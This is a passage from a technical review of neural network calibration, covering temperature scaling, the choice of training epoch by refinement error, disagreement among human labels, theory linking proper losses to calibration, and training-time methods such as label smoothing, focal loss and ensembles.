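Guo and colleagues' explanation for the overconfidence is that a network can overfit to log loss while its accuracy is still improving. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident. Late in the training of one network, log loss on the test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these features caused the miscalibration.

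These networks are old, but the explanation still matters for how to train. If further training improves the answers and makes only the confidence less reliable, stopping early to protect the confidence sacrifices accuracy to avoid an error that a single division could correct afterward.

### Refine first, calibrate afterwards

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, turned this into a general argument. Developers usually test a network after every epoch, which is one pass through the training data, and keep the version with the lowest loss on a validation set of held-out examples. That loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, and the two don't reach their lowest points at the same time. Suppose two epochs look like this:

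| Epoch | Refinement error | Calibration error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

The usual rule keeps epoch 50. But recalibration after training can remove the calibration error, which would leave a loss of 0.30 for epoch 50 and 0.26 for epoch 100. Choosing the epoch by refinement error alone would be better.

To do that, a developer has to measure refinement error separately. Berta and colleagues proved that for any proper loss it equals the loss that remains after the best possible relabelling of the model's outputs:

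$$\text{refinement error}(f) = \min_g \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{loss}(g(f(X)), Y)\bigr]$$

Calibration error is the amount that the relabelling saves, such as the 0.01 in the earlier rain example.

Nobody can search over every function $g$ with a finite validation set, because a flexible enough function would simply memorise the labels. Berta and colleagues therefore search only over temperatures:

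1. After each epoch, run the network on the validation set.
2. Find the temperature that gives the lowest log loss there.
3. Record that log loss as the estimate of refinement error.
4. At the end, keep the epoch with the lowest estimate, together with its temperature.

The estimate is biased because one temperature can't remove every kind of miscalibration and because the same data serve for both fitting and scoring. Berta and colleagues found that a more careful version with cross-validation worked no better, perhaps because fitting a single parameter causes little overfitting.

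The table gives the average log loss on test images for two image networks, trained ten times each on three datasets. Both columns include temperature scaling at the end, so the difference comes only from the choice of epoch.

| Dataset and network | Epoch with lowest loss | Epoch with lowest loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 |
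| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| House numbers, Wide ResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gains are 2 to 4% on the CIFAR datasets and close to zero on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, ECE also fell from about 2% to 1.6%, with little change in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by about half a point. These improvements are small but take almost no extra work. A developer who doesn't want to fit a temperature every epoch can choose the epoch by Brier score instead, which did about as well on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

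Berta and colleagues also tested three kinds of model on tables of data, such as medical or financial records. Choosing by refinement error helped on most tables with at least 10,000 rows. On smaller tables, the results were too noisy to show which rule was better.

A simple mathematical model shows why temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, can be enough to correct confidence. The model has two equally common classes whose features follow bell curves of the same shape around opposite centres. The direction of a linear classifier's weight vector determines how well it separates the classes, and the vector's length determines how confident it is. Temperature scaling changes only the length, so it can remove all the calibration error without changing the refinement error. Ordinary training may not get the length and direction right at the same moment. In this model, choosing a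 classifier by refinement error lowers the final log loss by 2% in one typical case and by up to 25% in others.

### Held-out labels and the limits of one number

Recalibration uses labelled data that could have gone into training, such as the 5,000 CIFAR-100 images in the calibration set. Developers already hold out a validation set to choose their settings, and Guo and colleagues note that the same set can serve for calibration. That works when labels are plentiful, but with few labels the correction may overfit, and Rahimi and colleagues advise a fairly large calibration set and few fitted parameters. The labelled cases must also resemble the data the model will be used on, because a temperature fitted on one kind of data often fails on another.

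A more basic objection is that a single temperature can't correct both overconfidence in one class and underconfidence in another. The earlier scan reader's 80% confidence was too high for "glioma" and too low for "no tumour". If the two predictions have the same logits in a different order, a single temperature changes both confidences in the same way.

Even simple data can require more. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, return to two bell-shaped classes but let one spread more widely than the other. The right correction then has a squared term:

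$$\sigma(az^2 + bz + c)$$

To see why, suppose healthy scans have logits close to zero, while tumour scans have logits scattered widely on both sides. A very low logit then points to a tumour just as a very high one does. Platt scaling and temperature scaling can't express this, since they only stretch and shift. (There is also a proof that temperature scaling fails when classes overlap in certain ways.)

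For problems with several classes, Berta and colleagues propose structured matrix scaling. It applies temperature scaling first and then fits the same parameters as matrix scaling, with a penalty on every departure from plain temperature scaling. The penalty is heavier on the parameters that mix classes, because there are so many of them. It weakens as the calibration set grows, so the method stays close to temperature scaling when data is scarce but can correct each class differently when there is more.

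*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares dozens of corrections on 1,791 combinations of model and dataset, ranking them by how much each lowers the Brier score. The Brier score is a proper loss, so it includes both calibration error and refinement error. A correction can't reduce refinement error, so any improvement in the score must come from better calibration. If a correction throws away useful distinctions, the score gets worse.

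Structured matrix scaling ranked first on average for problems with several classes. In image classification it beat about 95% of the other entries, while the uncorrected model beat fewer than 20%. Ordinary matrix scaling did little better than temperature scaling, so the structured version's penalties appear to matter more than the extra parameters. For two classes, the best methods were Platt scaling on the logits and two close variants, one of which includes the squared term.

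Histogram binning did well on ECE but often gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, attribute this to overfitting to one choice of groups. They also argue that fitting corrections with proper losses such as log loss causes overfitting, and they propose a different objective. *CalArena* suggests that a well-chosen penalty can control much of that overfitting.

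The benefit of recalibration depended heavily on the model. For older methods such as random forests and boosted trees, no correction consistently beat the uncorrected model on two-class tabular data. For image networks, nearly any sensible correction helped. The study included only 41 image experiments and none with language models. Berta and colleagues designed several of the leading methods, so a comparison by another group would be useful. They have published the code and data needed for one.

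### When people disagree about the label

All these methods treat one label per case as the truth. But people often disagree about what an image shows or what a sentence implies, and the single label is then usually a majority vote. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) tests what happens when a model's probabilities should match the share of people who choose each label.

Dogah used two datasets. One has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photos. The other has 100 judgments per sentence pair about whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In each of nine combinations of model and data, Dogah fitted one temperature on ordinary single labels and another on the share of people who chose each label, then compared the two on new cases. The temperature from single labels always gave a worse Brier score against the human shares, by only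 0.002 to 0.003 for photos but by 0.045 to 0.134 for sentence pairs. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern.

The size of these gaps is hard to interpret. The two temperatures came from different data and losses as well as different labels. The one based on human shares also had an advantage, because it was fitted with the same score and on the same kind of data as the test. The models were small, with at most 340 million parameters, and the largest gaps came from models that were right on only about half the sentence pairs.

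In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in which only the labels differed. They measured ECE by checking the model's confidence against one randomly chosen person's label for each case.

| Data and network | ECE, majority-vote labels | ECE, human label shares |
|---|---|---|
| Photos, ResNet-50 | 4.29% | 1.51% |
| Photos, vision transformer | 4.48% | 0.85% |
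| Sentences, RoBERTa | 10.55% | 3.22% |
| Sentences, DeBERTa | 11.63% | 3.45% |

A group of blurry photos that 70% of people call cats and 30% call dogs illustrates the cause. The majority label is "cat" for all of them, so log loss on these photos keeps falling as the model's confidence in "cat" approaches 100%, although only 70% of people would agree. The ambiguous photos lower the fitted temperature, which for the ResNet-50 was 2.03 with majority votes and 3.18 with human label shares.

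In a small artificial example of this kind, temperature scaling reduced the ECE against majority votes from 3.3% to 1.1% but increased the ECE against individual labels from 6.3% to 9.6%. A developer who checked calibration only against majority votes would have thought the correction worked.

More flexible corrections don't help if they use the same labels. Tao and colleagues tried a version that chooses a different temperature for each input, and it did no better than a single temperature. Changing the labels helped a great deal, even with a single temperature. One randomly chosen person's label for each calibration photo worked as well as the full set of 50, because over many photos the random labels occur in the right proportions. A hospital that has kept the individual readings behind its majority diagnoses could use them this way at no extra cost.

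When only the majority labels are available, Tao and colleagues suggest moving a little probability from the majority label to the other classes before fitting the temperature, with the amount based on the model's average uncertainty. This lowered the ResNet-50's ECE to 1.57%, but the reduction ranged from 9% to 77% across their eight tests. Some of those tests used skin images with simulated disagreement between doctors, which is weaker evidence than real readings by doctors.

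These results are mainly an objection to the labels used for calibration, and only secondarily to correcting confidence after training. What a confidence should refer to depends on the task. If the task is to predict whether readers will find a comment offensive, the split among readers is the right target. But a biopsy can settle whether a skin lesion is cancer. If 30% of dermatologists call a lesion malignant, the chance of cancer isn't necessarily 30%, so it would be better to calibrate against biopsy results where they exist.

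Correcting confidence after training can improve one measure while worsening another. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports results for temperature scaling on language tasks with no single right answer. For a method that samples many versions of a network's weights, scaling cut the ECE from 0.193 to 0.079 but moved the probabilities further from the annotators' label shares. For three simpler models trained on those shares, scaling moved the probabilities closer to them, and the ECE improved in two of the three.

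## The case that good training is enough

Some researchers think that a well-designed, well-trained network needs little or no correction to its probabilities. Networks usually train on a proper loss, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, so training should also produce good calibration. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, makes the same claim about logistic regression, a simple model that passes a weighted sum of the inputs through the sigmoid function. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show that training on a proper loss does not guarantee good calibration in general, and identify conditions under which a similar claim holds.

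### Why the textbook argument is too weak

According to the textbook argument, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is calibrated because it gives the true probability for every input. But the argument doesn't cover the networks people train in practice, since a network has a fixed size and layout, and training usually doesn't find the best version of it.

Błasiok and colleagues give an example with a single input, $x$. Half the cases are negative, with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. Every case below −1 is negative, every case above 1 is positive, and in between the two are equally likely. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth curve $\sigma(ax + b)$ to these steps, and log loss is lowest at about $a = 1.45$ and $b = 0$. The fitted model predicts a 67% chance of a positive at $x = 0.5$, where the true rate is 50%,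 and an 83% chance at $x = 1.1$, where the true rate is 100%.

More data would not help, because this is already the best curve for the whole population. Logistic regression could also have predicted 50% for every case, which is perfectly calibrated but has a higher log loss. Minimizing a proper loss therefore selects a miscalibrated model here, even though a calibrated one was available.

### No easy gains left

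Błasiok and colleagues replace the condition that the model has found the true probabilities with a much weaker one. In its simplest form, it requires that no relabelling of the model's outputs would lower its expected loss, which is equivalent to having no calibration error. The forecaster who says 50% every day meets this condition, but the logistic regression above does not, because changing every "67%" to "50%" would lower its loss.

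Some models can meet this condition easily. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups and gives each group one probability, so relabelling only changes the numbers attached to the groups, and training can set those directly. A neural network can't be expected to represent every relabelling, because some of them jump wildly between neighbouring scores. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only smooth adjustments. The post-processing gap is the most that such an adjustment could take off the squared loss:

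$$\text{pGap}(f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))^2\bigr] - \inf_{\eta}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x) - \eta(f(x)))^2\bigr]$$

The adjustment $\eta$ depends only on the forecast, its slope never exceeds 1 in either direction, and the adjusted forecast must stay between 0 and 1. The theorem ties this gap to the smooth calibration error described earlier:

$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \text{pGap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}(f)$$

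A model is nearly calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment to its predictions would lower the loss much, however far those predictions are from the true probabilities.

The proof for squared loss takes a few lines. Expanding the square shows that an adjustment $\eta$ saves

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(f(x))^2\bigr]$$

The first expectation is at most smCE, by the definition of smCE, and the second is never negative, so no adjustment can lower the loss by more than twice smCE. This gives the right-hand bound. For the left-hand bound, let $\beta$ be the smooth calibration error and $w$ the weight function that attains it. The adjustment $\beta w$ lowers the loss by $2\beta^2 - \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, which is at least $\beta^2$ because $w$ stays between −1 and 1. If an adjusted forecast goes below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the limit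 lowers the loss further.

Neither bound can be tightened. In the earlier two-day example, with forecasts of 0.49 for the dry day and 0.51 for the wet one, an adjustment can move them to 0.48 and 0.52, which reduces the squared loss by 0.0097, almost twice the smooth calibration error of 0.0049. At the other extreme, a forecast of 60% heads for a fair coin has a smooth calibration error of 0.1, and adjusting it could save only the square of that error, 0.01, out of a squared loss of 0.26. A developer watching the loss could easily miss a saving that small, although every forecast is off by 10 percentage points. "No easy gains left" therefore has to rule out even small savings.

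For log loss, the adjustment has to act on the logit instead of the probability. Suppose a forecaster says almost 0% on days when it rains 10% of the time and almost 100% on days when it rains 90% of the time. The smooth calibration error is about 0.05, but the reduction in log loss from relabelling the forecasts as 10% and 90% grows without limit as the original forecasts approach certainty. Błasiok and colleagues recover a two-way bound of the same kind by using adjustments that move each logit by at most 4. For two classes, temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 halves each logit, so it is one of these adjustments if no logit exceeds 8 in size. So when temperature scaling greatly reduces log loss, as it often did for the 2017 networks, training had missed an easy improvement.

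Błasiok and colleagues expect good training to leave no smooth adjustment that would noticeably improve a network's predictions, mainly because networks are deep. A few extra layers can carry out such an adjustment, so if one would noticeably improve a leading network, its developers would probably have found the improvement by adding layers and retraining. Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version of this for training that minimizes squared loss plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the model's complexity. If every smooth adjustment produces a model that training could also have chosen, and adds at most 1 to the complexity, the smooth calibration error of the best model is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. This is because any adjustment that reduced the squared loss by more than $\lambda$ would lower the total even with the added complexity, so the original model would not have been the best. Whether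 ordinary network training behaves like this is an open question, and Błasiok and colleagues call the connection heuristic.

### Training data and new data

The theorem is about loss over the whole population, not loss on the training examples. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) measured calibration on both training images and new ones. Networks trained with log loss were nearly always well calibrated on their training images, even while they still misclassified many of them. Poor calibration on new images therefore came almost entirely from calibration failing to carry over from the training images.

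In one experiment, a network learned to tell cars from trucks by training repeatedly on the same 10,000 images. Early on, its expected calibration error (ECE) on new images was below 5%, though it was still wrong more than 20% of the time. Later it memorised the training images and its confidence rose to nearly 100% on every prediction. Its ECE then rose almost to its error rate, because a model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers. A second network that kept receiving fresh images stayed calibrated.

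Across several designs, the gap in ECE between training and new images stayed below the gap in error rate. Carrell and colleagues observed this pattern but did not prove it, and the limit it implies is loose. The CIFAR-100 network that Guo and colleagues corrected was wrong on 28% of test images. If it made almost no errors on its training images, an ECE of up to 28% would have fit the pattern. Its actual ECE was 17%.

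*$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) proves a theorem for finite data, but it is far from practical use. The theorem covers training with a penalty on the squared size of the learned function, which is closely related to weight decay. A strong penalty stops the model from making useful adjustments, while a weak one lets it fit chance patterns. In the most favourable case, a model with one input, the formula gives a guarantee of about 0.2 for nine million examples, even at the best penalty strength. With more inputs, a smooth adjustment can produce a function outside the family being trained, and only a weaker result holds. The one-input case describes recalibration, whose only input is the model's score, so part of this theory also supports the rival view.

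Both of these theorems cover only two classes. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-way bound to many classes, matching the permitted adjustments to the strength of calibration wanted. It uses the idea to explain why language models trained only to predict text are often calibrated. For confidence calibration, the adjustments need only raise or lower the top answer's probability according to its current value, but for multiclass calibration they must respond to the whole list of probabilities. Training seems much less likely to have achieved every improvement possible through the second kind of adjustment, especially with 1,000 classes.

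### The image models of 2021

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues at Google, 2021) provided the best evidence for this view. It tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families on 79 datasets. The datasets were ImageNet, 75 artificially corrupted versions of it, a newly collected set of similar photos, a set of drawings and other renditions, and a set of photos chosen because an older network got them wrong.

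Two of the newest families, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, don't use convolutions, the layers that detect the same small pattern all over an image. Both were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks such as those in the 2017 experiments, and they kept their advantage after temperature scaling. They seemed to have become well calibrated without anyone designing them to be.

More pretraining data did not explain the difference. Minderer and colleagues pretrained two sizes of BiT, a convolutional network, on datasets of very different sizes, trained them further on ImageNet, and measured ECE after temperature scaling.

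| Pretraining images | ECE, smaller BiT | ECE, larger BiT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| 12.8 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

More data made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that the newer networks are well calibrated because, on huge datasets, the training loss is practically the same as the loss on new data. The finding is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't refute it. All of these networks finished their training on the same ImageNet photos, which they could overfit whatever they had seen before. Temperature scaling would also have removed most of the overconfidence that overfitting causes.

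Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary ImageNet photos. On heavily corrupted photos, they were better calibrated, particularly after temperature scaling. Calibration got worse for nearly every family as the corruption increased, but more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. The models that best combined accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also did so on the three natural collections.

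Small differences in ECE call for caution because, among the BiT networks, changing the number of groups used to compute ECE could change whether the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated. The comparison between model families is more reliable, since the results were similar with the Brier score, log loss and other versions of ECE.

Minderer and colleagues also asked which model to choose when one is more accurate and another is better calibrated. They compared a large BiT model with a small one whose error rate was 8 percentage points higher but whose ECE was 0.9 points lower. Each could abstain on its least confident answers for a fixed penalty. The large model had the lower total penalty unless the models abstained on more than about 70% of cases.

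That supports putting accuracy first, but the test was easy for a miscalibrated model. It compared the models at the same abstention rate, which, as with the scan reader, requires only a good ranking of cases. A fixed confidence threshold would have exposed the miscalibration much more.

### Label smoothing and other changes to the loss

Researchers have reported that label smoothing, a common training method, improves calibration. It takes a little of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it equally over all the classes, including the correct one. With 10% smoothing and four classes, the target for a scan labeled glioma becomes 92.5% glioma and 2.5% for each of the other classes.

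Minderer and colleagues trained versions of one network, EfficientNet-B4, with different amounts of smoothing and tested them on clean and corrupted photos. Before temperature scaling, the best-calibrated versions were trained with smoothing, and the best amount depended on how corrupted the photos were. After they fitted a temperature to each version on clean photos, the version trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. Smoothing had lowered confidence by an amount that happened to suit a certain level of corruption. They recommend training without smoothing and fitting a temperature afterwards. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites evidence that other calibration methods used during training can also give worse results after recalibration.

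The theorem predicts the drop in confidence, because log loss on smoothed labels is not a proper loss for the real ones. If the true probability of glioma is $q$, a network trained with 10% smoothing minimizes its expected loss by reporting $0.9q + 0.025$. It would report 74.5% for a scan with an 80% chance of glioma, and 92.5% for a scan where glioma is certain. A network with no easy gains left on this loss would be calibrated to the smoothed labels and underconfident about the real ones.

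Mixup has a similar effect. It blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so the network might learn to answer 70% glioma and 30% no tumour for a mixture of two scans. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) reports that confidence falls rapidly as the blending gets stronger, until the network is underconfident. The theorem would guarantee calibration on the blended images, but not on the unblended scans that hospitals use. Cropping or blurring images without changing their labels keeps the loss proper, but again for a different population from the one the model will be used on.

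Weak penalties are less of a problem, but in the penalized version of the theorem the guarantee loosens as $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so even $\lambda = 0.01$ permits a smooth calibration error of 0.1. The theorem doesn't determine whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident. A penalty on large weights discourages large logits, so underconfidence is more likely.

### Did later models break the trend?

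Critics reply that the good calibration results of 2021 did not last. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer, more accurate image models were underconfident on ImageNet and worse calibrated than an older vision transformer. This is a serious objection to any claim that calibration improves automatically as models improve.

But Minderer and colleagues' 2021 comparison also included an exception, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was strongly underconfident and was the only family in the comparison trained with label smoothing. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) likewise found two transformers underconfident on ImageNet.

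Minderer and colleagues' suggestion that architecture is a major cause of good calibration has held up less well. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was better calibrated than a vision transformer when both were trained on labelled images, and suggested that training data and objectives may matter more. Results for ConvNeXt alone also suggest that training matters. The base-size version had an ECE of 2.9% on ImageNet in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) and 9.4% in Hekler and colleagues' study, at nearly the same accuracy. Any difference in how the two studies grouped predictions is unlikely to explain a threefold gap, and the training recipe is a more plausible cause.

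If so, the newer models are not a counterexample to the theorem, because their training no longer minimized a proper loss on the kind of images used in the test. Nobody has shown this directly. Hekler and colleagues list augmentation, regularization, architecture and pretraining data among the possible causes, but did not separate their effects. That would require training the same design with and without each ingredient, as Minderer and colleagues did for label smoothing. Temperature scaling did cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%, which fits the theorem, since a model with a large calibration error must be easy to improve.

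Developers can check for that gain in their own models by fitting a temperature on held-out data. If the best temperature is far from 1 and log loss drops noticeably, training was not enough, and the fitted temperature can be used as the correction. A temperature close to 1 suggests that training was enough, but this evidence is weaker because it rules out only one kind of adjustment. A harder test is to fit a more flexible correction, such as isotonic regression, on one half of the held-out data and score it on the other.

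## The case for building calibration into training and the model

Recalibration can only adjust the scores a network already produces. If a network reports 95% for a clear photo and 95% for an ambiguous one, a correction that uses only the scores must give both photos the same new score. Some researchers conclude that a network should learn to estimate its uncertainty while it learns the task, when it can still use everything in the input. They have tried changing the labels and data, the loss, the starting weights, the training procedure and the model itself.

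### Labels and data

In symbols, label smoothing trains the network on the targets

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the smoothing, $K$ is the number of classes, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the log loss on smoothed labels splits into two parts:

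$$(1-\varepsilon)\times \text{log loss on the real label} \;+\; \varepsilon \times \text{log loss on a uniform label}$$

The second part is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, so label smoothing is ordinary training plus a penalty on confidence. The penalty is equally strong for an obvious tumour and a doubtful one.

Mixup changes the inputs as well. For two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ and a random share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the network trains on the blend $\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$ with the loss

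$$-\lambda \log p_{y_i}(\tilde{x}) - (1-\lambda)\log p_{y_j}(\tilde{x})$$

Here $p_{y_i}(\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the network gives to the first image's class. Ordinary training doesn't constrain the network's predictions in the space between training images. Mixup fills some of that space with examples whose correct label is split between the classes of the two mixed images. *On Mixup Training* (2019) compared mixup with temperature scaling on inputs unlike the training data. The temperature-scaled network was less confident than the mixup-trained one on real photos of unfamiliar classes, but noticeably more overconfident on images of random noise.

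### The loss

Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. If $p$ is the probability of that class, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With $\gamma = 3$, an example contributes an eighth of its log loss when the network gives the correct class a probability of 50%, and a thousandth when it gives 90%. Training therefore almost stops raising that probability once it is fairly high.

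Focal loss isn't proper. If there are two classes and the true probability of a tumour is 90%, the expected focal loss is lowest when the network reports about 77% for $\gamma = 1$, or 65% for $\gamma = 3$. The method works because this pull towards underconfidence counteracts the overconfidence that comes from memorising the training data. The sizes of the two effects vary between datasets, so somebody has to find the $\gamma$ at which they cancel for each one.

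Huang and colleagues object that methods which discourage confidence have no direct theoretical link to any measure of miscalibration. A calibration penalty has that link by design, because it adds a multiple of the measured calibration error to the log loss. Ordinary ECE is awkward to use as the penalty because training follows the slope of the loss, and ECE can jump when a prediction crosses from one group into the next. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) cites a version whose soft group boundaries let a prediction belong partly to several groups. Wang and colleagues cite another that replaces the groups with a smooth comparison between predictions.

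Carrell and colleagues found that log loss alone nearly always gives good calibration on the training images, so a calibration penalty computed on those images would have little to correct, even with softer boundaries. Computing the penalty on held-out images would work better, but it would use up the labelled data that recalibration needs.

### The starting weights

Training normally starts from random weights. A network that knows nothing about four classes should give each a probability of 25%, but *Uncertainty calibrated network initialization via pretraining with random noise* (2025) reports that untrained networks are already far too confident. Researchers at KAIST therefore train the network on random noise before showing it any real data, an idea they took from the developing brain, which is active before it receives any sensory input.

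*Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, April 2026) describes training a network on random noise with random labels before the real training. Because neither the noise nor the labels contain information about any class, the log loss is lowest when the network assigns every class equal probability, so the warm-up lowers initial confidence to about that level. Confidence can rise together with accuracy once the real training begins. The abstract reports significantly lower calibration errors as a result. KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability* (2026) suggests that nearly all deep learning models could use the method.

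It isn't clear why a network's initial confidence should still matter after many passes through the data. The CIFAR-100 network that Guo and colleagues corrected became overconfident because it overfitted, and starting with low confidence doesn't prevent overfitting. For the warm-up to help, it would have to change which solution the training reaches.

Older evidence suggests that pretraining can improve calibration. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) compared networks trained from scratch with networks first trained on a large photo collection. Pretraining at least halved the calibration error (the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy) on every dataset. Most of this comparison used networks without recalibration. Minderer and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining data and found no consistent effect on calibration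 after temperature scaling. The two results are compatible if pretraining mainly removes overconfidence that temperature scaling would also remove.

### The training procedure

Kalampalikis and colleagues train the network and its correction together. They argue that many different networks fit the training data about equally well, and that some may be easier to calibrate than others. Recalibration is limited to whichever network training happened to produce.

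They describe the network and the correction as players in a game where the correction moves first and anticipates how the network will respond. In practice the procedure is simple:

1. Run a batch of training examples through the network and the correction.
2. Compute one log loss.
3. Update both from that loss, with smaller steps for the correction.

The correction can be a temperature, a matrix or extra layers, but Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend using the network's own last layer. The method then consists only of training that layer at a lower learning rate, which on CIFAR-100 was a hundredth of the rate for the rest of the network. Fitting the correction requires no held-out labels.

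Since both players minimise the same loss on the same data, the best possible solution is the same as in ordinary training. Any improvement has to come from the path training takes and where it stops. Kalampalikis and colleagues concede that their updates don't guarantee the best solution to the game, and rely on their experiments to support the method.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, start from the observation that networks are often best calibrated early in training. They save a copy of the early network and use it as an anchor. The loss becomes

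$$\text{log loss} + \alpha\, D(p^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p) + \beta\, D(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's present probabilities $p$ are from a target. The first target is the early network's own prediction. The second, $q$, depends on how close the image lies to the centre of each class in the early network's internal features.

Some algebra turns this into something more familiar. Apart from a constant, the loss equals $1 + \alpha + \beta$ times the ordinary log loss on a blended label:

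$$\frac{y + \alpha\, p^{\text{early}} + \beta\, q}{1 + \alpha + \beta}$$

Anchoring is label smoothing with the amount of smoothing set separately for each image. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$, the label for the correct class is 89% if both targets give that class 60%, and 99.7% if both give it 99%. Plain label smoothing would use the same label in both cases.

### Several networks, or a spread of weights

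A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starts. If five networks all give a scan 95% for glioma, the average is 95%. If three give another scan 95% and two give it 30%, the average is 69%. A single network might have given both scans 95%, and temperature scaling could not then have separated them. Ensembles can therefore reduce refinement error as well as calibration error.

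But averaging the predictions of calibrated networks can make the result underconfident. Suppose scans with and without tumours are equally common, and two networks make independent mistakes. Each is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence. Both are right on 64% of scans and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68), but their averaged confidence is still 80%. The effect is smaller for real networks trained on the same images, because they share many mistakes.

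Averaging the networks' predictions lowers confidence, which helps if each network is overconfident but does harm if something else has already lowered their confidence. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (2021), Wen and colleagues found that combining ensembles with mixup could give worse calibration than either method alone, because together they lower confidence too far. Their remedy was to use mixup only for the classes on which the model was still overconfident. Another option is to recalibrate the ensemble as one would a single network, by fitting a temperature to the averaged probabilities.

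Bayesian methods replace the handful of networks with a probability distribution over all possible weights, giving more probability to weights that fit the data well. The prediction is an average over that distribution, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Monte Carlo dropout approximates it with little computation by running the same input many times during use, switching off random units each time, and averaging the answers. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) argues that approximating the distribution over weights quickly becomes inaccurate and takes too much computation as models grow.

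One way to save computation is to treat only the last layers as uncertain. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested a Bayesian method of this kind on CIFAR-100. Its ECE was 6.6% with one random sample per image and 2.3% with ten, compared with 27% for the uncorrected network. However, its accuracy was 53%, compared with 65% for the uncorrected network, and its Brier score was slightly worse.

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions instead of weights. Used as an output layer, it compares the features of a new input with those of reference examples. Its predictions vary little when the input is near many of these examples, but vary widely when it is far from all of them, which moves the averaged class probabilities towards being equal. This lets a network lower its confidence on unfamiliar inputs, which a softmax layer has no mechanism to do.

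Newer methods put Gaussian processes inside transformers, so that each attention block (the part that combines information from different positions in the input) outputs a mean and a variance. Dao and colleagues report that earlier methods of this kind often improved calibration but greatly reduced accuracy. They attribute the loss to treating each block separately, which breaks the correlations between blocks that the network learned in pretraining. They instead train one small model to imitate the whole sequence of blocks. It has 2.7 million parameters, compared with 6.2 million in the original image network, and they report better calibration without the loss of accuracy. Their comparisons include temperature scaling. Their method starts from a pretrained network, so building uncertainty into a model doesn't always require training it from scratch.

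### What the methods cost

| Method | Extra cost in training | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, focal loss | One strength to tune | None |
| Mixup | Blending images, one setting to tune | None |
| Noise warm-up | A run on noise before the real data | None |
| Joint training | One more learning rate to tune | None |
| Early anchoring | A shorter first run, two weights to tune | None |
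| Ensemble of five | Five trainings | Five passes per input |
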